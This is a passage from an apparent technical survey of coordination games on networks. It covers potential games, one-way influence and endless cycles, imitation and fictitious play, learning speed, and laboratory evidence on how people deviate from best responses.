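| A on 0, B on 1 | −78.6 | −100.8 |

The split in which each group plays its favourite action is an equilibrium in both columns, but it has the highest potential only in the second. Neary shows that this split is an equilibrium if the smaller group's preferences are strong enough, which here means that q_B is at least 11/19 (about 0.58). For the split to maximise the potential, q_B must exceed 15/19 (about 0.79) and q_A must be below 5/19 (about 0.26). When q_B is between 11/19 and 15/19, the split can last without noise, but log-linear learning moves away from it.

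With the weaker preferences, everyone earns more in either uniform state than in the split. A member of A, for example, earns 10 × 0.57 = 5.7 in the split and 19 × 0.43 = 8.2 when everyone plays 0, the action that A likes less. With the stronger preferences, no state is better than the split for both groups. Each group prefers the split to coordination on the other group's favourite.

When two groups have few links between them, much weaker preferences are enough to give a split higher potential than uniform play. Suppose the two triangles from earlier sections, A-B-C and D-E-F with a link between C and D, have thresholds of q and 1 − q respectively. When A, B and C play 1 and the others play 0, P is 3 − 7q. Both uniform states have P = 0, so the split has higher potential whenever q is below 3/7. If all six players were linked to one another, the split's potential would be 3 − 15q, and q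 would have to be below 1/5 for the split to have higher potential.

Two groups may also dislike each other's company. In *Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2021), everyone chooses between two online platforms and agrees which is better. People want to be with their own group and away from the other. In one example, group A has 17 members and group B has 13. On the better platform, each match within a group is worth 0.84 to members of A and 0.95 to members of B. On the worse platform, it is worth 0.16 to members of A and 0.05 to members of B. Everyone loses 0.45 for each member of the other group on the same platform.

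The game here still has a potential despite avoidance because the avoidance is mutual. The two people on a link always receive the same payoff from it, so the sum of these payoffs over links is an exact potential, equal to half the total payoff.

| A's platform | B's platform | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | 88.9 |
| Better | Worse | 118.1 |
| Worse | Better | 95.9 |
| Worse | Worse | −73.8 |

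The first three states are equilibria, and the potential is highest when the larger group has the better platform to itself. If group B joined it there, B's 78 internal links would gain 0.9 each, or 70.2 in total, but the 221 links between the groups would lose 99.5 in total. Integration would have the highest potential if the distaste were below about 0.32 per person. Lynham and Neary conclude that a planner who wants integration should improve the better platform, and that improving the worse one never achieves it. The potential is consistent with this, since improving the worse platform reduces what B gains by moving.

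### Different stakes

A match may also matter more to one player than to the other. For example, a small supplier may depend on using the same software as its largest customer, while the customer hardly cares. The two weights on their link then differ, and no exact potential exists. A weighted potential may still exist, which is enough to ensure that improvement paths end.

Let g_i be player i's gain from choosing 1 while all neighbours play 0, which is usually negative. The payoff is

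u_i = x_i(g_i + sum of k_ij x_j over neighbours j).

A weighted potential with positive constants w_i is an exact potential for the game in which each player's payoff is u_i/w_i. In that game the weights on a link are k_ij/w_i and k_ji/w_j, and an exact potential requires them to be equal. Hence

w_i/w_j = k_ij/k_ji

on every link. This is possible only if both weights on each link have the same sign. Now follow the links round a loop, from player 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The ratios w_1/w_2, w_2/w_3 and w_3/w_1 multiply to 1, so the ratios of interaction weights must do so too:

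k_12 × k_23 × k_31 = k_21 × k_32 × k_13.

The same must hold for loops of any length: the product of the weights is the same in both directions.

This condition is also sufficient, given that the two weights on every link have the same sign. Set w_1 = 1 for one player and use the link ratios to work outwards to everyone else. Two routes to the same player form a loop, so they give that player the same constant. The weighted potential is then

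P = (sum of (k_ij/w_i) x_i x_j over links) + (sum of (g_i/w_i) x_i over players).

The leanings g_i appear in the potential but not in the condition, so improvement paths end whatever thresholds the players have, even thresholds that make one action best regardless of what the neighbours do.

Two kinds of network always meet the condition. The first is a tree, which has no loops, so its players can have any positive stakes on any link. The limit of n(n + 1)/2 switches on a tree still applies, because rescaling a player's payoffs leaves best responses unchanged. The second is a network where each player has a single weight for all of their links, as with averaged payoffs, where that weight is 1/d_i. Both products then contain each player's weight once. In both kinds of network, the rescaled weights are equal in the two directions, so simultaneous updating still never cycles through more than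 two states.

A triangle can fail to have a weighted potential. Suppose player 1 gives a weight of 2 to player 3 and 1 to player 2, player 2 gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 3, and player 3 gives 2 to player 2 and 1 to player 1. The product of the weights around the triangle is 8 in one direction and 1 in the other. If each player prefers action 1 when at least half of the total weight is on neighbours playing it, each player copies the neighbour with the larger weight. Player 2 copies player 1, player 3 copies player 2 and player 1 copies player 3, and they can go on switching forever, as the next part shows. Deleting any one link turns the triangle into a line and restores a weighted potential. Without the link between players 1 and 3, for example, the constants for players 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 4.

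A game can fail the condition without allowing endless play. If q is 0.3 in this triangle, each player needs a weight of only 0.9 on action 1, so either neighbour is enough. Best responses are the same as with equal weights, so every improvement path ends. But at q = 1/2, even weights of 1.1 and 1 allow endless play, because each player follows the slightly heavier neighbour whenever the two neighbours disagree.

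### One-way influence

The lighter influences in the triangle never decide anything at q = 1/2, so deleting them changes no one's behaviour. The result is a directed ring like the one in the first section, where three people round a table each match only the person on their left. One of the two weights on each link is now zero, and no positive constants can make up for that. The endless loop has six switches, where a state such as 100 means that only player 1 plays 1:

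| State | Who switches | Whom they copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Player 2 to 1 | Player 1 | 1 − q |
| 110 | Player 1 to 0 | Player 3 | q |
| 010 | Player 3 to 1 | Player 2 | 1 − q |
| 011 | Player 2 to 0 | Player 1 | q |
| 001 | Player 1 to 1 | Player 3 | 1 − q |
| 101 | Player 3 to 0 | Player 2 | q |

The last switch leads back to 100. Every switch is an improvement, and the gains around this cycle add up to 3. No function can therefore rise with every improvement, because its value at 100 would have to be greater than itself. Apt and colleagues give the same construction for directed rings of size three or more.

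One-way influence causes this trouble only when it runs in a loop. Suppose the players can stand in a line so that each responds only to those ahead. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, list the players' payoffs from front to back and rank the lists by the first entry that differs. When a player switches, the payoffs of everyone ahead stay the same and the player's own payoff rises, so the new list ranks higher whatever happens further back. The list can rise only finitely many times, so the improvement paths end, even though the game has neither an exact nor a weighted potential.

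On the directed ring, a random order of moves breaks the loop, as the first section showed. If the two players who want to switch are equally likely to move next, play that starts at 100 ends at all-0 with probability 2/3 and at all-1 with probability 1/3.

With n players, the first player in each run of neighbouring 1s wants to switch to 0, because the player before is on 0. The player just after the run is on 0 and wants to switch to 1. Equal numbers of players therefore want to switch each way, and the number on 1 behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that ends at 0 or n. If m players start on 1, play ends at all-1 with probability m/n, after m(n − m) switches on average. The threshold q affects neither number. With 1,000 players, half of them on 1, play takes 250,000 switches on average, whereas players on a two-way ring of the same size would stop within 2,000.

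When all players update simultaneously, the process is no longer random, so the pattern never stops moving. As in the three-player case, it moves one place round the ring at each step, so a lone 1 among n players returns to its starting place after n steps. Separate directed rings of 3, 5 and 7 players, each with a lone 1, would together repeat their state only every 105 steps.

### Switching up, then down

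Even with one-way influence, a coordination game with two actions always has an equilibrium, and from every state some improvement path reaches one. The two-stage path of earlier sections, in which all switches to 1 come before any switches to 0, does so in at most 2n switches. The argument requires only that the game be supermodular, not that it have a potential. A game with one-way links is still supermodular, because no one's gain from choosing 1 falls when someone else switches to 1. From 100 on the directed ring, players 2 and 3 switch to 1 in the first stage, and play stops at all-1.

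If the next player to move is drawn at random, play will follow such a path sooner or later. Arditti and colleagues use this to show that one-at-a-time random updating reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 on every directed, weighted network. But the argument gives a very poor estimate of how long this takes. The chance that the next 2n draws pick the right players in the right order is at least (1/n)^(2n). For three players this is 1/729, although on the directed ring each switch has an even chance of ending play. In a game with a potential every improving switch makes progress, but here a switch may undo an earlier one.

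Arditti and colleagues also let players' preferences change over time. In one seven-player network, only player 1's preference varies, and the others follow the majority of the players they listen to. Player 2 listens only to player 1, and each later player has three neighbours, at least two of them lower-numbered. As long as player 1 would go along with unanimous neighbours on either action, everyone reaches agreement and stays there, even if player 1's preference keeps changing. But if player 1 sometimes insists on action 1 and at other times on action 0, the whole network can move back and forth between all-1 and all-0 forever.

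Two opposed leanings can also create disagreement that neither would create alone. In a five-player network from the same paper, full agreement is the only equilibrium when one particular player alone leans towards 0, or when another alone leans towards 1. When both lean, a mixed state becomes an equilibrium in which these two players are indifferent between 0 and 1.

### Three actions

The up-then-down argument needs actions with a common order, so that every switch is either up or down. With three actions, a directed network may have no equilibrium. *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* (Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) gives an example with three players on a directed ring. Each player receives 2 for matching the player before it, plus 1 for choosing a favourite action.

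| Player | Actions available | Favourite | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a | Player 3 |
| 2 | a, c | c | Player 1 |
| 3 | b, c | b | Player 2 |

Suppose player 1 chooses a. Player 2 does best to match player 1 on a, for a payoff of 2, rather than take the bonus of 1 for c. Player 3 cannot choose a, so it chooses its favourite, b. Player 1 then does best to switch to b to match player 3. But if player 1 chooses b, player 2 cannot match it and chooses c, player 3 matches player 2 on c, and player 1, who cannot choose c, returns to a. Whichever action player 1 chooses, the others' best responses give it a reason to switch, so no state is an equilibrium.

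Every player here wants to match, yet each ends up choosing their favourite exactly when the player before does not. Three players on a ring cannot all do this, because following the pattern once around the ring would reverse the first player's choice. This conflict cannot arise when all players share the same two actions, because matching then always means choosing the same action.

The original example of Apt and colleagues has nine players and uses no bonuses or unequal weights. Three extra players each copy one member of the ring and pass that action on to the next, which doubles the copied player's influence. Another three have only one action each and replace the bonuses. Apt and colleagues also show that the small version is close to minimal, because a directed ring always has an equilibrium if at most two players have bonuses or at most two links have a weight other than 1.

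Play can continue forever even when everyone can choose any of the three actions. The three uniform states are then equilibria, but play may be unable to reach them. Apt and colleagues construct a network of twelve players in which only three links run one way. From one starting state, nine players are so well matched that they never want to move, whatever the other three do. Those three form a ring like the one above, and their fixed neighbours supply the bonuses. No improvement path from that state ends, so drawing players at random doesn't help.

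These failures require both one-way links and more than two actions. If every link is two-way, with the same weight in both directions, the total weight of the matched links plus the players' bonuses is an exact potential for any number of actions. If links are one-way but there are only two actions, the up-then-down path always exists.

This two-way guarantee covers games that reward players only for matching, with equal weights at both ends of each link. *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) considers arbitrary symmetric two-player games on two-way networks and shows that the network game can have an equilibrium even when the two-player game has none. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium for two players, but on a triangle it has one in which each player makes a different choice. When the two-player game does have an equilibrium,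 the network game can still lack one unless the network is bipartite.

Deciding whether a directed network has an equilibrium is NP-complete when players may have different sets of actions. The proof in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each true if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "x is true" or "y is false". The network has one player for each variable, who chooses between "true" and "false", and a ring of three players for each clause, which has no equilibrium on its own.

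Each ring player stands for one of the clause's three conditions and has one extra action, the value that would satisfy that condition. A link of weight 4 from the variable's player makes this action the best choice whenever the condition holds. A ring player who takes this action stops responding to the ring, so the other two can settle. If no condition holds, all three keep responding to the ring and never settle. The network therefore has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment of values makes every clause true.

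### When some want to match and others to differ

If one player on a link wants to match and the other wants to differ, the two weights have opposite signs, and no choice of positive constants can reconcile them. Let player 1 be the one who wants to match, and start with both on 1. Player 2 switches to 0 to be different, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to 1, and player 1 follows again:

11, 10, 00, 01, 11.

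This chase passes through all four states, and in each, exactly one player wants to move. The link therefore has no equilibrium, and play cannot stop under any order of moves.

Larger populations can contain such links and still settle. Suppose player 1 follows the majority and has two other friends who already match player 1. When player 2 moves away, player 1 stays, and the two stop switching. As an earlier section explained, endless switching in such threshold games requires a mixture of types when players move one at a time, but a mixture does not always produce it.

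*Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (Ramazi and Roohi, 2022) shows that the same population can do either. Its example has 42 people who all watch one another. There are 31 coordinators, who play 1 if enough others do, and 11 anti-coordinators, who play 1 only if few enough others do. Their thresholds differ from person to person.

One equilibrium has all 31 coordinators on 1 and all 11 anti-coordinators on 0. The most demanding coordinator needs 25 others on 1 and sees 30, while the most tolerant anti-coordinator accepts 18 and sees 31. But play can also become trapped where only 7 to 12 people are on 1. Thirty-three people then never switch, and seven of them are on 1. Among the other nine are three anti-coordinators who accept up to nine others and two coordinators who need at least ten. Suppose the three anti-coordinators are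 on 1, which makes ten in all. One possible cycle is:

1. The two coordinators see ten others on 1 and join, which makes twelve.
2. Two of the anti-coordinators now see more than nine others and leave, which makes ten.
3. The coordinators now see fewer than ten others and leave, which makes eight.
4. The two anti-coordinators see no more than nine others and return, which makes ten again.

This trap differs from the loop on the directed ring, where a random order of moves soon leads to agreement. Here play is confined to a set of states that contains no equilibrium, and Ramazi and Roohi prove that no order of moves leads out of it. The population fluctuates even without noise and on a complete network, where everyone observes everyone else.

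### Games close to a potential game

The previous section split averaged payoffs on a star into a best-fitting potential and a remainder that circulates. Ozan Candogan, Ishai Menache, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo showed in 2011 that every finite game can be split in a similar way into a game with an exact potential, a harmonic game, and a non-strategic part in which players' own actions don't affect their payoffs. In a harmonic game, the payoff changes that all players could get by switching add up to zero at every state. The chase between a player who wants to match and one who wants to differ is harmonic if both care equally, because one would always gain as much by switching as the other would lose by switching.

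When each player has two actions and payoffs add up over links, the game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part. The potential part keeps every player's leaning and gives both ends of each link the average weight, (k_ij + k_ji)/2. The harmonic part contains the remainder, which is half the difference between the two weights at one end and minus half that difference at the other. A one-way link of weight 1 is therefore the sum of a two-way coordination link of weight 1/2 and a chase with weights of 1/2 and −1/2.

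Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, prove that when each player's payoff is a sum over links, splitting the game into potential and harmonic parts connects no players who weren't already linked. In other games, the split may connect two players who both influence a third. In their example, seven players follow their neighbours and an eighth buys a good only if no neighbour has it. The harmonic part, which keeps this game from being a potential game, involves only players near the eighth.

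The size of the harmonic part limits how badly the potential can mislead. When player i switches, i's gain differs from the change in the best-fitting potential by at most

(1/4) × (sum of |k_ij − k_ji| over i's neighbours).

Let ε be the largest of these values over all players. If players switch only for gains above ε, every switch raises the potential, so play must stop at a state where no one can gain more than ε. In the triangle with weights of 1.1 and 1, ε is 0.05. Each switch in the endless loop at q = 1/2 gains exactly that much, so players who ignore gains that small never enter the loop. On the directed ring with q = 1/2, ε is 1/2, and the guarantee holds trivially because no one can ever gain more than that.

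This limit depends on how unequal each player's own links are and does not grow with the population. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for players who choose from a continuous range, such as a level of effort. The error in that result is proportional to the largest asymmetry in the network.

Real players may not ignore small gains. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo prove in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* that if players take every improvement, play eventually stays among states where no one can gain more than ε times the number of states. Once play only revisits old states, every improving switch is part of a loop. The changes in the potential around a loop sum to zero, and each gain exceeds the corresponding change by at most ε. The gains around the loop therefore add up to at most ε times its length, and no single gain can exceed that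 total.

For the triangle with weights of 1.1 and 1, this bound is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, eight times the gain that players in the loop actually make. With 30 players and two actions each, there are over a billion states, so the bound is useful only if the asymmetry is tiny.

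## Learning by imitation and from past play

The ascent argument requires a game with a potential and players who switch only when it raises their own payoffs. The previous section changed the game, while this one keeps two-way links and equal stakes and changes how players choose. Some copy a successful neighbour, and others respond to everything their neighbours have done since play began.

### Copying the neighbour who earns most

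*Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017) defines the standard imitation rule, in which a player compares their own payoff with their neighbours' payoffs and takes the action of whoever earned most. If both actions tie for the highest payoff, the player keeps their current one. An imitator doesn't need to know the payoff table, but a neighbour's payoff also depends on that neighbour's own neighbours.

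Imitation can mislead, as in the example of the six stag hunters. Triangle A-B-C hunts the stag, triangle D-E-F hunts hare, and a link joins C and D. A, B and C earn 10 each, D earns 9, and E and F earn 6 each. This is an equilibrium, so best responders would not switch. But an imitating D sees C earning 10 and switches to the stag. D's payoff falls from 9 to 5 because its only stag-hunting neighbor is C, whereas C already had two. The potential Φ falls by the same amount, from 15 to 11.

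The players now stop changing their actions, but they are not at an equilibrium. C has gained a third partner and earns 15, so D keeps copying C, although D earns only 5 and would earn 9 by returning to hare. E and F each earn 6 and see that D earns less, so they stay with hare.

A harmful switch can also lead to a better state. With Morris's payoffs at q = 0.4, a match on 1 gives 0.6, a match on 0 gives 0.4 and a mismatch gives nothing. The first triangle plays 1 and the second plays 0. D again copies C, and D's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This time E and F earn only 0.4 each after D switches, so they copy D, and everyone ends on 1. P falls from 0.2 to 0 and then rises to 1.4. Without noise, best responders could not follow this path, because P falls along the way.

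The number of neighbours matters too, because summed payoffs grow with it. In a variant of the example, a hare hunter, H, replaces the second triangle. H has four neighbours, C and three other hare hunters, and earns 12 only because it has that many links. C earns 10, copies H and drops to 9. A and B are left with one stag partner each, so they follow C, and everyone ends up hunting hare. If the hunters compared average payoffs per link, C's 3⅓ would beat H's 3, and H would copy C. Averaging reverses who copies whom here, even though it leaves every best response unchanged.

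Imitation also depends on parts of the payoffs that do not affect best responses. Suppose a central player has four leaves, q is 0.3, and only the centre and one leaf play 1.

| Payoffs | Centre | Leaf on 1 | Each leaf on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Morris's reduction | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

In both versions, each of the other three leaves would gain 0.7 by switching to 1. In the standard form, they see the centre earning less than they do, so they stay on 0 forever. With Morris's payoffs, they see the centre earning more, so they all switch. The threshold alone does not determine what imitators do. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) finds a similar effect in large populations divided into communities, where links between communities can create rest points that are not Nash equilibria.

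### When imitators stop switching

*The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders* (Cao, Riehl and Ramazi, 2022) proves that imitators on any network stop switching if each earns more when a neighbour plays the same action. In the payoff table, this means a > c and b > d. A coordination game instead requires a > d and b > c. The stag hunt is a borderline case because b = d, but *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) states the condition in a form that includes it.

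To see why the condition is enough, suppose play went on forever. After some time, the only switches left are those that recur infinitely often. Among these, choose one in which the copied player earns the most. Say i switches to 1 by copying j, who earns M. If more neighbours join j on 1, j's payoff cannot fall. Neither j nor any neighbour of j on 1 will leave, because they would have to copy someone earning more than M, which no longer happens. So j stays on 1 and keeps earning at least M, and i never has a reason to switch back. This contradicts the assumption that i's switch to 1 recurs.

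This argument also holds when players update simultaneously. In the stag hunt, two neighbours who start with different actions would then swap actions forever if they both best responded. If they imitate instead, the stag hunter copies the hare hunter, who keeps hunting hare, and they settle after one update.

Some coordination games don't meet the condition. For example, if two hare hunters compete for the same hares, the payoffs might be a = 5, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 4. Matching is still best, but a hare hunter earns more beside a stag hunter than beside another hare hunter, so the theorem gives no guarantee on an arbitrary network. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) proves that coordination payoffs are enough when everyone interacts with everyone else.

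Imitators differ most from best responders when players want to choose differently from one another. Suppose three friends each earn 1 for every friend who chooses differently. One plays action 1 and earns 2, while the other two play action 0 and earn 1 each. One of those two copies the high earner. The player left on 0 now earns 2, so one of the others copies that player. The imitators keep switching forever, whereas best responders would not have moved, because no player can earn more by switching. Cao and colleagues show that large classes of imitating populations outside their condition never settle, even if all players have the same payoffs. Best responders with identical payoffs and two actions always settle when they move one at a time, because every symmetric two-action game has an exact potential.

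A more cautious imitator copies the highest earner only if switching would raise the imitator's own payoff, a rule Sakhaei and colleagues call rational imitation. Every switch then raises P, so the ascent argument applies again, and D would never have switched away from the hare. Play can still stop before it reaches an equilibrium. The three leaves on 0 in the standard form would gain by switching, but they have no higher-earning neighbour who plays 1.

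Sakhaei and colleagues also consider networks that mix best responders, imitators and rational imitators. If there are two actions and everyone's payoffs satisfy both pairs of inequalities, play settles with probability 1 when a random player moves at each step. When a player switches to 1, no one playing 1 earns less and no one playing 0 earns more, so the switch cannot make anyone less inclined to play 1. A path of switches to 1 followed by switches to 0 therefore reaches a resting point, as in a supermodular game.

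Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023), in *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, ask whether a mixture of best responders and imitators settles whatever order the players move in. On a line or a ring, they count the runs of neighbours who share an action. A new run could appear only if someone left an action that both neighbours share, but a best responder would lose by doing so and an imitator would have no one to copy. The number of runs therefore never rises, and they show separately that the borders between runs eventually stop moving. They extend the result to trees in which players with three or more neighbours are more than two links apart, and leave open whether it holds on other networks. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) adds players who want to differ and finds that very large populations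 can then have continua of resting points.

Imitation can also be gradual. In Cimini (2014), *Evolutionary network games*, a player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its action with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Cimini approximates a coordination game on a network by assuming that everyone faces an average neighbour. Imitators all end up playing the same action, determined by how many start on action 1, while best responders can end up split between the two actions.

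### Responding to past frequencies

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, all players choose at the same time in each round. Each starts with an arbitrary action and then best-responds to how often the others have played each action so far. On a network, let f_j be the share of past rounds in which player j played 1. Player i then plays 1 if the sum of f_j over i's neighbours exceeds q d_i.

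A player who responds to the past may lose by switching, given what the neighbours do now. Yet the potential still guides play if we evaluate it at the frequencies:

P(f) = (sum of f_i f_j over links) − q × (sum of d_i f_i over players).

After t rounds, suppose the players choose the actions y. Each frequency moves from f_i to f_i + (y_i − f_i)/(t + 1), and P(f) changes by

G/(t + 1) + (sum of (y_i − f_i)(y_j − f_j) over links)/(t + 1)².

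Here G, which is never negative, is the total the players would gain by best-responding to the frequencies instead of randomising at their own current frequencies. The second term is the effect of neighbours moving together, which can make the potential fall under simultaneous best response. With m links, this term lowers P by at most m/(t + 1)² in each round.

The sum of 1/(t + 1)² over all rounds is finite, so the total of these losses is bounded. The sum of 1/(t + 1) is infinite, so if G stayed above some positive number, P would rise without limit, which is impossible. G also cannot keep returning to such a level, because the frequencies move so slowly late in play that each return would last for a number of rounds proportional to t, long enough to raise P by a fixed amount. G therefore goes to zero, and the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria, including mixed ones in which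 players randomise.

Monderer and Shapley proved this convergence for potential games in a second 1996 paper, according to *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023). *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) identifies fictitious play as a case of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method with step size 1/(t + 1).

The actions themselves need not converge. Suppose two linked players start on 1 and 0, q is 1/2, and a player who faces a tie repeats their last action. They play as follows:

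| Round | Actions | Frequencies of 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 3/5, 2/5 |

The frequencies approach one half, which is a mixed equilibrium, but the players never match, whereas they would match half the time if they randomised independently. At q = 0.3, both would see a frequency of 1/2 after the second round and play 1 from then on. In this case, memory is enough to stop the swapping that would last forever under simultaneous best response.

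### How slow fictitious play can be

Convergence can take extremely long when players have more actions. Panageas and colleagues construct games in which two players always receive the same payoff. With four actions each, the payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
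| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium has a payoff of 7. If players start in the bottom left corner and take turns best-responding to current actions, they reach it in six switches, each of which raises the payoff by 1. Fictitious play follows the same path, but each new action must make up for the payoffs that the old one would have earned over the whole past. The new action catches up by only 1 per round. If players keep their current action when tied, they spend 7 rounds at a payoff of 3, then 28 at 4, 141 at 5 and 846 at 6. They first play the equilibrium in round 1,026. With six actions each, they take about 4.7 million rounds to reach it, by the same calculation.

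Panageas and colleagues prove that with n actions each, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4^n × ((n/2 − 2)!)^4, however players break ties. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, show that play can be even slower with many players who have only two actions each. Their game takes a doubly exponential number of rounds, at least 2 to a power proportional to 2^n, where n is now the number of players. Their theorem covers potential games in general, where a payoff need not be a sum over links, so it does not show that a coordination game on a network can be this slow.

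### How inertia makes actions settle

Inertia is a fixed chance that a player repeats their last action, whatever their rule recommends. For best responders, it has the same effect as the random activation described in an earlier section. Under fictitious play, if only one of the mismatched pair switches in round 2, their actions match. One player is then indifferent between the two actions and the other strictly prefers the shared one, so neither switches again.

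For larger networks, suppose players remember only the last k rounds. There is always a positive chance that everyone repeats their action for k rounds, after which each player's memory contains only the current state. If someone would then gain by switching, there is a positive chance that this player switches alone and everyone repeats their action for another k rounds. So, as with random updating, play eventually follows an improvement path to an equilibrium with probability 1. Once the players' memories contain only the equilibrium, they stay there.

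This proof works only because memory is limited. If players remember everything, the number of repeats needed to outweigh the past grows with time, and the chance of that many repeats shrinks. Inertia does not help with imitation either. Hunter D would still choose the stag, because repeating an action and copying C lead to the same choice.

### Small and large steps

Players can also adjust probabilities gradually. Under multiplicative weights, each player chooses 1 with some probability and, after every round, multiplies the odds of choosing 1 by

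exp(η × expected gain from choosing 1 over 0).

The step size η determines how strongly players react. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the expected potential never falls, even when everyone updates at once. Each player moves towards a higher payoff given the others' current probabilities. Moving together introduces an error, but this error grows with the square of the movement, so small steps keep it below the gain. On a network, the step must be smaller when players have more neighbours, because more neighbours move at the same time.

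Large fixed steps can bring the swapping back. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two players who each want to use the less crowded of two machines. Relabeling one player's machines turns this into a coordination link with q = 1/2, and the step size in their example becomes η = 10. If the players start with exactly opposite leanings, one player's probability of choosing 1 eventually alternates between about 0.86 and 0.14, while the other's does the reverse. At any η up to 8, the same start would lead both to choose 1 with probability 1/2.

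The cycle at η = 10 is fragile, since a small departure from exactly opposite leanings more than doubles at each step and pushes the two players towards the same action. But Palaiopanos and colleagues show that play can be chaotic when the machines differ. Cycles and chaos both disappear if players replace the exponential update with a linear one, multiplying each action's probability by 1 minus the step size times its cost and then rescaling. For any constant step size that keeps these factors positive, the expected potential then improves at every step until play reaches a fixed point.

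Learning with small steps can still be slow. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player potential games in which multiplicative weights needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to come close to an equilibrium, even if the steps shrink over time.

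## What experiments with people show

The theorems assume that players respond to what their neighbours are doing now, and that any mistakes follow a known pattern. In laboratory experiments, people best-respond most of the time, but their deviations are less random than the models assume, and this can change which outcome a group reaches.

### How often people best-respond

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, arranged groups of 20 people in a ring, each with the two nearest people on either side as neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue at the same time. A person earned 1 unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their favourite colour. The favourites alternated round the ring, and the bonus was 1 unit in some groups and 3 in others. People saw only their neighbours' last choices. They did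 not know their neighbours' favourites or earnings, the shape of the network or the number of rounds.

Everyone wants to match their neighbours, but the bonus lowers a person's threshold for their favourite colour to (4 − bonus)/8. With a bonus of 1, a person prefers to choose their favourite if at least two of their four neighbours choose it. With a bonus of 3, one neighbour is enough.

In this experiment and a second one described below, 96 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed the other 4 per cent and found that people deviated less often when doing so would lower their payoff more, as the logit rule assumes. The best-fitting β was 1.5. Under the logit rule with that value, people choose a deviation that lowers their payoff by 1 unit 18 per cent of the time, by 3 units about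 1 per cent of the time, and by 5 units about once in 1,800 choices.

The experiment's design partly explains the 96 per cent. Mäs and Helbing gave people exactly the information they needed to best-respond and withheld what they would need to imitate successful neighbours or plan ahead. Once a group has settled, repeating one's last choice also counts as a best response.

### Mistakes with a purpose

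Lim and Neary gave people more information by telling them the payoffs and, after each round, showing them how many people had chosen each action. In each of 12 sessions, 20 people spent 200 rounds playing Neary's game, in which groups A and B favour opposite actions and everyone interacts with everyone else. About 92 per cent of choices were best responses, but the deviations fitted neither the logit rule nor uniform mistakes.

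People who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, while people who had just best-responded deviated 3 to 4 per cent of the time. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. A few habitual deviators could produce the same pattern, and Mäs and Nax did find differences between individuals. But they found little clustering of deviations over time, perhaps because their participants knew too little about the others to send signals. In Lim and Neary's sessions, deviations also became rarer as play went on, whereas the standard models keep the noise constant.

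The group that liked an outcome less deviated from it more often. In the first game, when action 1 was the best response, members of B, who preferred action 0, deviated 21 per cent of the time and members of A 2 per cent. The logit rule predicts a difference in this direction, because members of B lose less by deviating. When everyone plays 1, a lone deviation lowers the payoff of a member of B by 0.33 and that of a member of A by 0.57.

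Lim and Neary reject the logit rule because, in their regressions, deviations depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from deviating. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, for members of one group with the same best response, both payoffs depend only on how many others play 1, and whenever one rises the other falls in a fixed proportion. The regressions can separate the two effects only by comparing different groups or different best responses. The repeated deviations are a more serious problem for the logit rule, because under that rule each mistake is independent of the last.

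The amount of noise may also depend on the setting. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinate more often when the payoffs in the games they face come from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise, which they link to limited mental resources. A β measured in one experiment may therefore not apply in another.

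### Does play move to the highest potential?

The game in the ring experiment has an exact potential, which is the number of matched links plus the product of the bonus and the number of people on their favourite. The ring has 40 links, half of them between people with the same favourite.

| State | Potential with a bonus of 1 | Potential with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one colour | 50 | 70 |
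| Everyone on their own favourite | 40 | 80 |

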